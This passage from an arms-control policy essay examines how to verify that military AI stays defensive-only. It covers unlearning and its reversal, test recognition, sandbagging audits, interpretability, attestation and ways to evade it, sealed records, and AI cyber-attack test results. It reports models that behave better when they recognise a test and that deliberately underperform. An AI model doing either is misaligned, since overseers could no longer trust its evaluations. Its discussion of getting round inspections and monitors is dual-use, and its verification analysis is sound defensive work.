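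Defenders of unlearning think better techniques could fix this. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to restore the knowledge. Removal lasted if it did not disturb the model's general performance, but a disturbance of only 0.1% could make it reversible. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that this happens because most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and retraining easily reverses those changes. A method that also changes weaker patterns left the model with markedly less cybersecurity knowledge after retraining.

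These improvements could help a company that publishes its weights. They would do less for arms control, because a host that removes knowledge from a finished model can keep a copy of the original and reinstall it without retraining.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A host could avoid creating a dangerous original model by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. For the battery, it would train the model on pictures of birds, aircraft, drones and missiles, but not vehicles, ships or buildings.

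O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text, after filtering out documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

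In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model of the same size treated with RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training.

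These are real gains, but undoing them would cost very little by military standards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable documents could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. This would take a single fine-tuning run of about ten hours on one high-end chip. The 300 million tokens used for fine-tuning are less than 0.06% of the model's original training data.

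Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment matches the battery more closely, because it used specialised models. They trained networks with between 8 million and 3 billion weights to predict missing parts of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing families until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip, cost $47 to $79, and used well under 1% as much computing as the original training.

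Smaller models recovered even more cheaply. On one set of viral proteins, the models with 8 million and 35 million weights had caught up by the first check, at a calculated cost of less than 15 cents. A compact image-recognition model for the battery might have only a few million weights. Results from protein models do not carry over directly to image models, but they give no reason to expect that a small specialised model would be hard to retrain.

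Leaving out the data does not remove the whole ability either. As the protein models grew, the filtered ones still improved about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with other proteins. A model trained on aircraft would likewise learn about edges, shadows and metal surfaces, which are also useful for finding trucks. A larger model may not even need retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant passage. An operator might similarly get a general vision model to find a target by showing it a few pictures.

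All this makes the draft's limit on fine-tuning hard to set. A filtered model might fail with a limit of $100 and pass with a limit of $10, but the promise would then mean very little. The host could also ignore the declared model and train a truck detector from scratch, or download one. A more useful test would compare the declared model with the best one freely available. If fine-tuning the declared model produces a truck detector no sooner and no better than starting from the free one, the declared model gives the host no advantage. That is a weaker promise than the draft makes, but testers could check it, and it would remain meaningful as retraining became cheaper.

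### A model too small to hide much

The host could make a stronger claim by limiting what the model receives. Suppose a small network gets only six numbers for each object: its height, speed, heading, rate of climb, distance and strength of radar echo. It cannot recognise the shape of a truck, because it receives no images. Inspectors could confirm that no images reach it by tracing the wires from the cameras.

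They could also test such a network almost completely. If they divide each input into 20 levels, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in about a minute. Because this covers every combination, they would not miss a rare one by chance. They could still miss behaviour that occurs only at values between the levels, but formal verification can sometimes prove that a property holds for those values too. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that each had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons.

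The proof would cover only the weights the inspectors examined. After retraining, the same network could favour slow objects near the ground, and the checkpoint would have to stop the battery from firing at them. But retraining could not enable it to distinguish an army truck from a bus if both produced the same six numbers.

Harack and colleagues suggest two other checks that suit a small network. The parties could cap a model's size below the smallest size that anyone thinks could pose a serious threat. Inspectors could also run the host's training method on data they already know, to see how capable the resulting model should be. If the declared model performs much worse than expected, the host may be hiding something. For a network with a few thousand weights, repeating the training might take minutes.

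Without camera images, the model would have more trouble distinguishing drones from birds, because a small drone and a large bird can fly at the same height and speed and return similar radar echoes. It would therefore waste more interceptors on birds or miss more drones. The host could have a person watch the camera screens instead, but one operator could not keep up with a swarm. A host that expects swarms will want the model to use the cameras, and inspectors would then have to test a larger network.

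### Models that recognise a test

Large general-purpose models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

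Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not show that they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* also depends on the models answering honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of relying on their answers. In all six models studied, a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

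At least one model has behaved differently when it recognised a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not want) on the company's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, so the original result was largely due to the model recognising the tests.

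The evidence is mixed, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much as they otherwise would when their output stated that they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation. Inspectors might have to decline too, and the treaty would need to specify whether an inconclusive test counts against the host.

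The danger with a small neural network that processes radar data is that the host could build in behaviour that stays hidden during tests. The network will not work out on its own that inspectors are watching. Testing it on data recorded from real batteries would help, because the test would then differ less from ordinary service than a simulation does. But the host would have to supply the recordings, and the rival could learn from them what the radar can detect.

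### Finding deliberate underperformance

A developer can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues staged a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five language models, two of which concealed some of their ability. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had prepared the models.

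The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly identified the other three as underperforming. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct example of the test task, which restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so the team still falsely accused some of them.

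That confusion would matter less to arms inspectors, who do not need to know whether the host hid an ability or the model learned it quickly, because the draft claim forbids both. The battery's model fails if one labelled picture of a truck is enough to make it detect trucks.

The technique worked only when the example came from the same kind of task that the model was underperforming on, so testers who never thought to train the model on ships would not recover a hidden ability to find them. Taylor and colleagues add that other models may be harder to unlock than theirs. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of an ability hidden so well that ordinary training would have no trace of it to strengthen. A host with years to prepare and a strong motive could also put more effort into hiding an ability than a team of three or four researchers.

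### Looking inside the model

If tests can mislead, inspectors might try to read a model's abilities directly from its internal activity, using tools from interpretability research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain real information about the activity. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was being tested, although its output did not mention this.

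Interpretability tools are better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned but warns that "failure to do so tells us little". Verifying that a system is only defensive requires evidence that it lacks offensive abilities, so inspectors would have to rely on the kind of negative result that Nanda considers weak evidence.

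Leading researchers have also lowered their expectations of fully explaining how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Nanda's team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models in 2025. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but it now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor models' internal activity.

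Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers have relied on reading it. Newer models do more of this reasoning internally, which Lindsey gives as a reason for urgency. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Inspectors who rely on written reasoning will therefore see less of how a new model reaches its answers.

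Anthropic also controls its models' training and wants its tools to work, whereas inspectors would examine a model trained by a government that might want the tools to fail. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a tool that read models' internal activity correctly raised suspicion about one underperforming model. But the opposing team had given honest models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives, and these caused false alarms. Fujimoto and Benz do not yet consider interpretability conclusive, so a host could plausibly dispute an unfavourable reading.

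Inspectors would need access to the model's internal activity to use the tools, and that access could reveal how to evade the battery. The host might accept this if the tools ran on a computer it controlled and reported only an agreed result, but inspectors would have to trust that computer. For now, inspectors could cite a suspicious reading as grounds to demand more tests, but a clean reading would add little to the results they already had.

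## Showing that the approved software is what runs

Test results apply only to the file the testers examined, and an engineer can replace that file minutes after the inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. It affects the checkpoint's code as well as the model.

Air-defence crews need software updates because a new drone may return an echo that the model misclassifies as a bird, or hackers may find a flaw in the operating system. The draft claim therefore allows changes with 30 days' notice, although forbidding them would solve the problem. Inspectors need a way to tell which software a battery is running on a given day, preferably without seeing it.

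### Fingerprinting the approved file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function called SHA-256 reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An inspector can therefore take home the hash of a secret model, watch the host hash the file again on the next visit, and compare the two hashes to see whether the model has changed.

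Since the host prepares the files, it could try to make a harmless model and an offensive one with the same hash before the first inspection. With SHA-256, the best general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. But researchers have found serious flaws in some earlier hash functions, and Harack and colleagues suggest using several at once so that a cheat would have to defeat them all.

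Hashing protects a secret only if the rival cannot guess it. If the host hashes a radar setting that has 10,000 possible values, the rival can hash all 10,000 and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A hash also shows that a file has changed but not by how much. Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen changes the hash as completely as installing a new targeting model. The host should therefore hash the model, the checkpoint code, the operating system and the display software separately, so that a repair to one does not require checking the others again.

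Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a weapon with a device that periodically hashes the weapon's software and broadcasts the result. This would let a rival check the software between visits, but the host could have the device hash an approved copy on a spare disk while the weapon's computer ran something else. To prevent this, the chip that runs the software has to do the hashing.

### Attestation, step by step

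An attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software it has loaded. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer certifies, but no one can use that public key to forge a signature. The procedure for the example battery would have four steps.

| Step | What happens | What the inspectors have to trust |
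|---|---|---|
| Approve | Both sides hash the software and weights that passed the tests | The hash function, and that the testers had these same files |
| Measure | At start-up, permanent code in the chip hashes each program and the weights before loading them | That the permanent code works as documented |
| Sign | The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the inspectors have just sent | That nobody has copied the private key |
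| Compare | The inspectors check the signature and compare the hashes with the approved ones | The manufacturer's certificate, and that this chip is the one controlling the battery |

The random number prevents the host from recording one good answer and replaying it for years.

If the control computer has an AI chip as well as an ordinary processor, both have to report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a commercial system that does this, in which the AI chip releases the keys that protect its data only after attestation succeeds.

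Secure boot prevents a chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the chip's manufacturer normally grants this approval, though it may be possible to transfer that power to inspectors. The host would then need its rival's permission to run new software on its own air defences.

A measurement at start-up can miss later changes, such as a newly loaded model. Harack and colleagues suggest a ledger in which the chip permanently records the hash of every model it loads and the time. Inspectors who requested this record once a month could find out that a battery had run a different model for an afternoon. They also discuss hardware that answers a challenge every few seconds, which would make tampering harder. But the answers would show the rival exactly when the battery was switched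 on, so the host would probably prefer the monthly request.

Even perfect attestation only identifies the software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's system, points out that attestation does not show that the code is correct. If the testers failed to notice that the approved model can find trucks, attestation will still confirm that all 50 batteries have the approved model.

### Who made the chip and who holds it

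The host's own factory could keep a copy of the private key for a chip it made, while a chip made by the rival's industry could contain a hidden way to switch off the host's air defences. Inspecting the finished chip would not rule out either risk. Harack and colleagues report that nobody knows how to check an advanced chip, with tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart proves little about another.

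Random sampling would help if the inspectors could recognise an altered chip by taking it apart. Suppose the parties buy 100 chips and the inspectors choose 50 at random to destroy. If five of the 100 are altered, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is altered, the chance is 50%. A single battery with an altered chip would break the agreement but add little to the host's strength, so the parties might accept those odds.

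Older chips are easier to examine, because microscopes can reliably image circuits with larger parts and a single layer. They are also slower, but a checkpoint and a small network that sorts radar tracks both need little computing power, so the host could use an old, fully documented chip for both. The host would need a faster chip only if the network also used camera images, and inspectors could not check that chip as well.

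Securing a chip in the inspected state's possession is harder than securing its manufacture. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the system relies on whoever physically holds the machine not to attack the hardware. Researchers with physical possession have broken the protections behind attestation in current commercial products. The manufacturers can fairly reply that they never promised to withstand such attacks, and that a cloud-computing company risks losing customers if it attacks its own machines. In arms control, however, the holder is the state suspected of cheating, and it has government laboratories and plenty of spare chips to practise on.

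Newer research often makes the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel and Nvidia hardware to attest to properties of large AI models, but it excludes physical attacks, including swapping one AI chip for another. A host that wanted to cheat might start with such a swap.

Baker and colleagues add that manufacturers usually cannot repair a security flaw in hardware they have already made. The researchers estimate that replacing four million high-end AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, one new chip for each of 50 batteries would cost $1.5 million, so the parties could afford to replace the chips whenever someone found a flaw. Finding a better design that both governments trusted would be harder.

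### Tying a model to one machine

Harack and colleagues consider several ways to show that the model inside a weapon is the approved one. All of them need hardware that does not yet exist in a reliable form.

| Method | How it would work | Main cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Both sides watch the model being loaded; the device encrypts it with its own key, and inspectors record a hash of the encrypted copy | Inspectors need physical access to the device for later checks |
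| Licensed chip | The chip runs a model only with a signed licence for that model on that chip | The battery may stop working if a licence expires |
| Device binding | The device encrypts the model and then permanently disables its ability to load another | No updates |

The fingerprint is the least speculative. The key could come from tiny irregularities in a wrapping around the chip, so cutting through the wrapping would destroy the key. Inspectors could then check the fingerprint without being able to read the model, even if they had captured the device. Harack and colleagues think several years of focused work might produce the necessary hardware, but they call its feasibility very uncertain. They also question whether a similar wrapping, used for device binding, could survive ordinary wear. On a missile battery, the wrapping would face the harsher strain of being shaken at every launch.

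Licences have a commercial precedent, since Intel sells some processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In an arms-control agreement, it matters who issues the licences, because a rival with that power could refuse to renew them the week before it attacked. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the other side can see each one but cannot block it. That would suit air defence better, although the inspected state would need well-protected backups in case an enemy sabotaged the computer that issues the licences.

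Device binding would prevent the host from repurposing the hardware or copying the model elsewhere. It would also mean that the host could update the model for new drones only by replacing the whole device. With only 50 batteries, the host might be able to replace a cheap device in each one once a year, but not every week during a war.

Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to check a model without relying on the chip's private key. Inspectors would send a puzzle that the chip could solve in about 50 milliseconds only if it already had the approved model in memory. A large model takes seconds to load, so a chip running a different one would answer too late. This would not work for the battery's compact model, although its small size makes it easier to test. A file of 3.5 megabytes takes less than a millisecond to load at 10 gigabytes per second, so the host could switch models between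 puzzles unnoticed.

### Monitoring the computer's emissions

A computer gives off faint radio waves, called Van Eck radiation, whose pattern depends on the instructions it is carrying out. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor that learns the normal pattern during an inspection and raises an alarm if an unfamiliar one appears. The sensor would not depend on accurate reports from the host's chip. It would also reveal little about the code, because the signals from programs running at the same time are hard to separate.

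He cites DARPA-funded research that detected malicious software inserted into a system more than 99% of the time, and concludes that the same process could detect prohibited AI activity "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". The experiment does not support that conclusion, because it involved a different task. Malicious software adds instructions that the computer would not otherwise carry out, whereas a retrained model performs the same multiplications in the same order with different numbers, so the pattern a sensor measures might hardly change. A sensor would be more likely to detect an additional program or a model with a different structure.

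False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. Mittelsteadt warns that ageing chips, power lines and jamming equipment can all alter the signal, and the battery's computer would sit beside a powerful radar. If 50 sensors each made one judgment a minute and 0.1% of those judgments were false alarms, the inspectors would receive 72 false alarms a day. Harack and colleagues doubt that the method would work on AI weapons, particularly if the owner tried to deceive it.

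### Sealed records of each engagement

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check how a state has used its weapons. Their 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concerns a ban on autonomous weapons. The ban would allow automatic defence only when waiting longer for a human decision would be too dangerous, and it would never allow automatic attacks on people.

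ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* describes a proposal under which states would keep records of their use of force and a treaty organisation would help to authenticate them. Cryptography would tie each record to a particular weapon and time, and possibly a place. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) argues that such records can help prove that a person controlled an attack by an uncrewed vehicle. The same method could help show what the example battery fired at.

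For every launch, the battery would save the radar track, the camera images, the model's proposal, the checkpoint's decision and the time. It would hash this record together with the hash of the previous one and send the result to the rival. Altering a record would change its hash, and deleting one would break the chain. If the rival later said that a battery had fired at a convoy at 14:05 on 3 May, the host could show it the records for that afternoon and keep the others secret. The host could also send one combined hash a day for all 50 batteries, instead of one per launch, so that the rival could not count the launches.

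Harack and colleagues think this approach needs only some changes to how data moves, and no speculative technology. The seal proves that nobody has changed a record since the battery sent the hash, but a computer could be programmed to seal a false radar track. Counting the interceptors would help, because every missing one should have a record. The rival might also have its own radar data, or wreckage from the site, to compare with the records.

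The host may not want to open any records until the war is over, because they would reveal how well its radar works. Sealed records could therefore discourage a state from misusing its batteries and help settle disputes afterwards, but they would give no warning of an attack.

### Why data centres are easier to verify

Harack and colleagues are much more optimistic about data centres than about weapons. They think that, after a few years of serious effort, states could verify rules on the computing done in data centres. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but say that researchers must first solve a long list of technical problems. They describe six sources of evidence, each of which should eventually be enough by itself to verify compliance: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews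 with staff, and national intelligence.

Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so inspectors can check for hidden projects by accounting for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares jobs that used 7 million, and inspectors confirm this by rerunning random parts of them on a computer that both sides trust. At most 200,000 chip-hours remain, so the operator cannot have hidden a training run there that needed 5 million.

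This accounting would not work for the battery, because fine-tuning a small model can take less than a day on one chip and choosing a target takes a fraction of a second. A data centre also stays in one place, has room for instruments and can tolerate a short interruption, whereas a battery may have to fire while under attack.

Rerunning random samples would be useful for batteries, however. The host could seal the model's inputs and outputs as it seals launch records, and inspectors could then choose 300 input-output pairs at random. A neutral laboratory would run the approved model on those inputs and compare the results with the sealed outputs. If the host had used a different model whose answers differed in 1% of cases, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. This check does not depend on the battery's chip, but the host would have to give the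 laboratory some of its radar data.

Several groups want to build better hardware for data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a proposal for hardware-enabled guarantees. An extra processor would sit beside the AI chip, monitor the data going in and out, and sign statements about what the chip had done. If someone tampered with the enclosure around both, the device would erase its secrets and disable the chip. According to the proposal, about $30 million over three years could fund a prototype advanced enough for industry to develop further.

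Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They caution that most of the methods they studied need years of research and that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They suggest that, in the meantime, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that the United States develop such tools at a national laboratory and suggests Sandia, which developed neutron detectors for New START inspections.

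An enclosure that disables its chip when it detects tampering would be risky in an air-defence battery. A nearby explosion might set it off, and an enemy could try to trigger it. The host might accept a version that recorded the tampering and kept working, but that version would make cheating easier.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to rely on the battery's hardware. It lets a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. The host would first commit to the approved weights by publishing something like a hash. It could then prove that a particular output, such as "drone", came from those weights and a particular input. The host could not produce a valid proof if it had used other weights, no matter who made the chip.

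*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that producing such proofs typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computing as the original calculation. One system needed about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a language model with up to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) says that checking a proof takes little computing but producing one remains the bottleneck, and describes efforts to speed this up with specialised chips. The Institute for Progress calls purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

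That judgment may not apply to a small defensive model. Suppose the battery's computer performs 10 billion multiplications a second, and proving a result takes a thousand times as much computation as producing it. Proving one result from an image-recognition model that needs 300 million multiplications per picture would take about 30 seconds. A missile flying at 700 metres per second would travel 21 km in that time, so the battery would have to fire first and produce the proof afterwards. For a radar model that needs 5,000 multiplications per result, the proof would take about half a millisecond. Real proofs also have fixed steps that would lengthen both times, but proving the radar model's results still looks practical.

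*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a faster method that adds only milliseconds. The computer commits to all the intermediate steps of a calculation, and the other side checks a few of them. The method relies on the observation that models that behave differently also have different internal activity, so a few checks should expose a substitute. The assurance is only statistical, and a lightly retrained copy of the approved model might be harder to catch than a completely different model.

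### A second computer

Attestation and cryptographic proofs cover only computers that the host has declared. The host could leave a declared computer unchanged, split the cable from the radar, and run another model on an undeclared machine the size of a paperback. Every signature and proof from the declared computer would still be valid. Inspectors would have to search the battery for extra hardware, and Harack and colleagues warn that such searches become harder as computers and transmitters shrink.

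The parties can make a second computer less useful. If the checkpoint accepts only proposals signed by the attested chip, the second computer cannot order a launch. The radar could also encrypt its data so that only the attested chip can read it, and a second computer connected by a split cable could not use the data. Inspectors would then have to examine the radar's encryption hardware as carefully as the chip itself.

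Encrypting the camera images would achieve less, because the host could put an ordinary camera next to the battery, or almost anywhere else, and connect it to any computer. The agreement should therefore concentrate on the radar and the launchers, which are much harder to duplicate.

### Approving an urgent update in wartime

Suppose a third country attacks the host on Monday night with a new kind of drone that the batteries' model labels as a bird. Engineers retrain the model to recognise it by noon on Tuesday, but 20 drones will get through every night until the host installs the new weights.

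| Rule | Further drones that get through | How long an untested model is in service |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice | 600 | Not at all |
| Test first, within three days | 60 | Not at all |
| Install immediately, test within three days | None | Up to three days |

No government would accept the first rule during a war, and few would accept the second. The third could work if the parties limited it to the model's weights. The network's structure and inputs would have to stay the same, and any change to the checkpoint would still need 30 days' notice.

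To prevent either side from controlling updates alone, the battery's chips could require signatures from any two of three parties: the host, the rival and a neutral testing body. The host would send a sealed copy of the new weights to the neutral body, which would confirm that the model's structure had not changed and sign without waiting for a full test. The host could then install the update the same day, and attestation would show which batteries had it.

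The testers would have until noon on Friday. If the model failed, the host would have one day to restore the old weights. If the testers missed their deadline, the update would stay, because otherwise someone could weaken the host's defences by delaying the test. Once the new model passed, the neutral body would cancel approval of the old one, so nobody could later reinstall a version with known flaws.

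A dishonest host might declare one emergency after another to keep an untested model in service. To limit this, the parties could allow four failed updates a year and any number that pass. An honest host could then respond to a new drone every week. With three days of testing and one of restoration for each failed update, a dishonest host could run a prohibited model for at most 16 days a year.

Whether 16 days is tolerable depends on the battery's other limits. The checkpoint would still block launches against ground targets, and the interceptors would still reach only 15 km. Without those limits, even four days might be enough to prepare a surprise attack. The parties would therefore have to compare the testing period with the breakout time, the time the host would need to turn its permitted systems into prohibited ones.

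The rule would be much harder to keep if the rival had sent the drones. The rival would learn from news of an update that the host could now recognise them. The host could hide the timing of updates by sending the rival a sealed hash every day, with a new random number each time, whether or not the software had changed. But it would probably stop cooperating with the rival's inspectors once the two were at war. The chips' ledgers and the sealed records could still show afterwards what the batteries had run and what they had fired at, if the host was willing to open them.

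## The case of cyber defence

Hardening is the most difficult function to certify in a defensive-only claim, even though it looks the least threatening, since a repaired program cannot attack anything. The difficulty arises because an AI system that repairs software has to find the same flaws as an attacker. Inspectors also have no physical limit to measure, such as an interceptor's range, because a flaw found on one computer exists on every computer in the world that runs the same software.

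The example battery needs this kind of repair. Suppose the host declares an AI system that looks for flaws in the batteries' control software. If that software includes Linux, a free operating system used worldwide, a flaw that would let an intruder shut down the host's batteries might also let the host shut down the rival's.

### The four steps of automated repair

| Step | What the system does | Value to a defender | Value to an attacker |
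|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches the code for a likely flaw | Shows what to examine | The same |
| Prove | Produces an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program | Shows that the flaw is real | A starting point for an attack |
| Patch | Changes the code to remove the flaw | Closes the hole | A hint about where unrepaired copies are weak |
| Test | Tries the triggering input again and checks that the program still works | Shows whether the patch works | Little |

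An attacker needs only the first two steps. The attacker must still work out how to turn a crash into control of the computer, but the defender's system has already found the flaw that causes the crash.

A host might offer to leave out the second step, so that its system writes patches for suspected flaws without ever triggering them. Three of the seven finalists tried this in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated repair systems that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, reports that those teams limited the number of such patches and held them back, because without a triggering input they had less evidence that a patch was right.

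### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The final ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers took real open-source programs, many of them important to infrastructure or health care, and planted 63 flaws in them. A system scored points for triggering a flaw and more points for patching it.

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

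DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any scored success, including triggering a flaw or judging someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure is high partly because seven systems did the same work in parallel.

Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary automated testing, which feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs, could find 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. They also gave Claude Code, a general coding agent running a model from early 2025, the input that triggered each flaw and asked it for patches. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found that 20 of these patches were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. Newer models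 probably do better, but a wrong patch can do harm once it is public, because it draws attention to a flaw that is still open.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12. The organisers passed the flaws from the final to the programs' maintainers. A military that ran the same contest in secret would have had 25 previously unknown flaws in real software to use as it liked. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 more flaws in widely used software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

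### The UK institute's hardest network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for AI models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI gave the models only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

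| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, the best model had broken into a small, weakly defended AISI network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

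The conditions favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A set-up error also let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended. The network was smaller and tidier than most real ones.

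AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. A government that held the weights could get similar results, since it could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

Both successful models are general-purpose, and they succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, the same skills an engineer needs to track down a difficult bug. Governments want such models for defence, and *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes British officials testing them on the government's own networks. If a host declared a model this capable as its repair system, it could not truthfully claim that the model was unable to attack, and inspectors could disprove the claim in a day for a few hundred dollars.

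GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would not have supported the opposite claim. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve a model's results. A certificate based on such failures would also have to expire quickly, because so much changed between April and December.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody could see how to exploit them, so they stayed in the code. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use two of them to take over web servers, and reported this to the foundation that maintains PHP.

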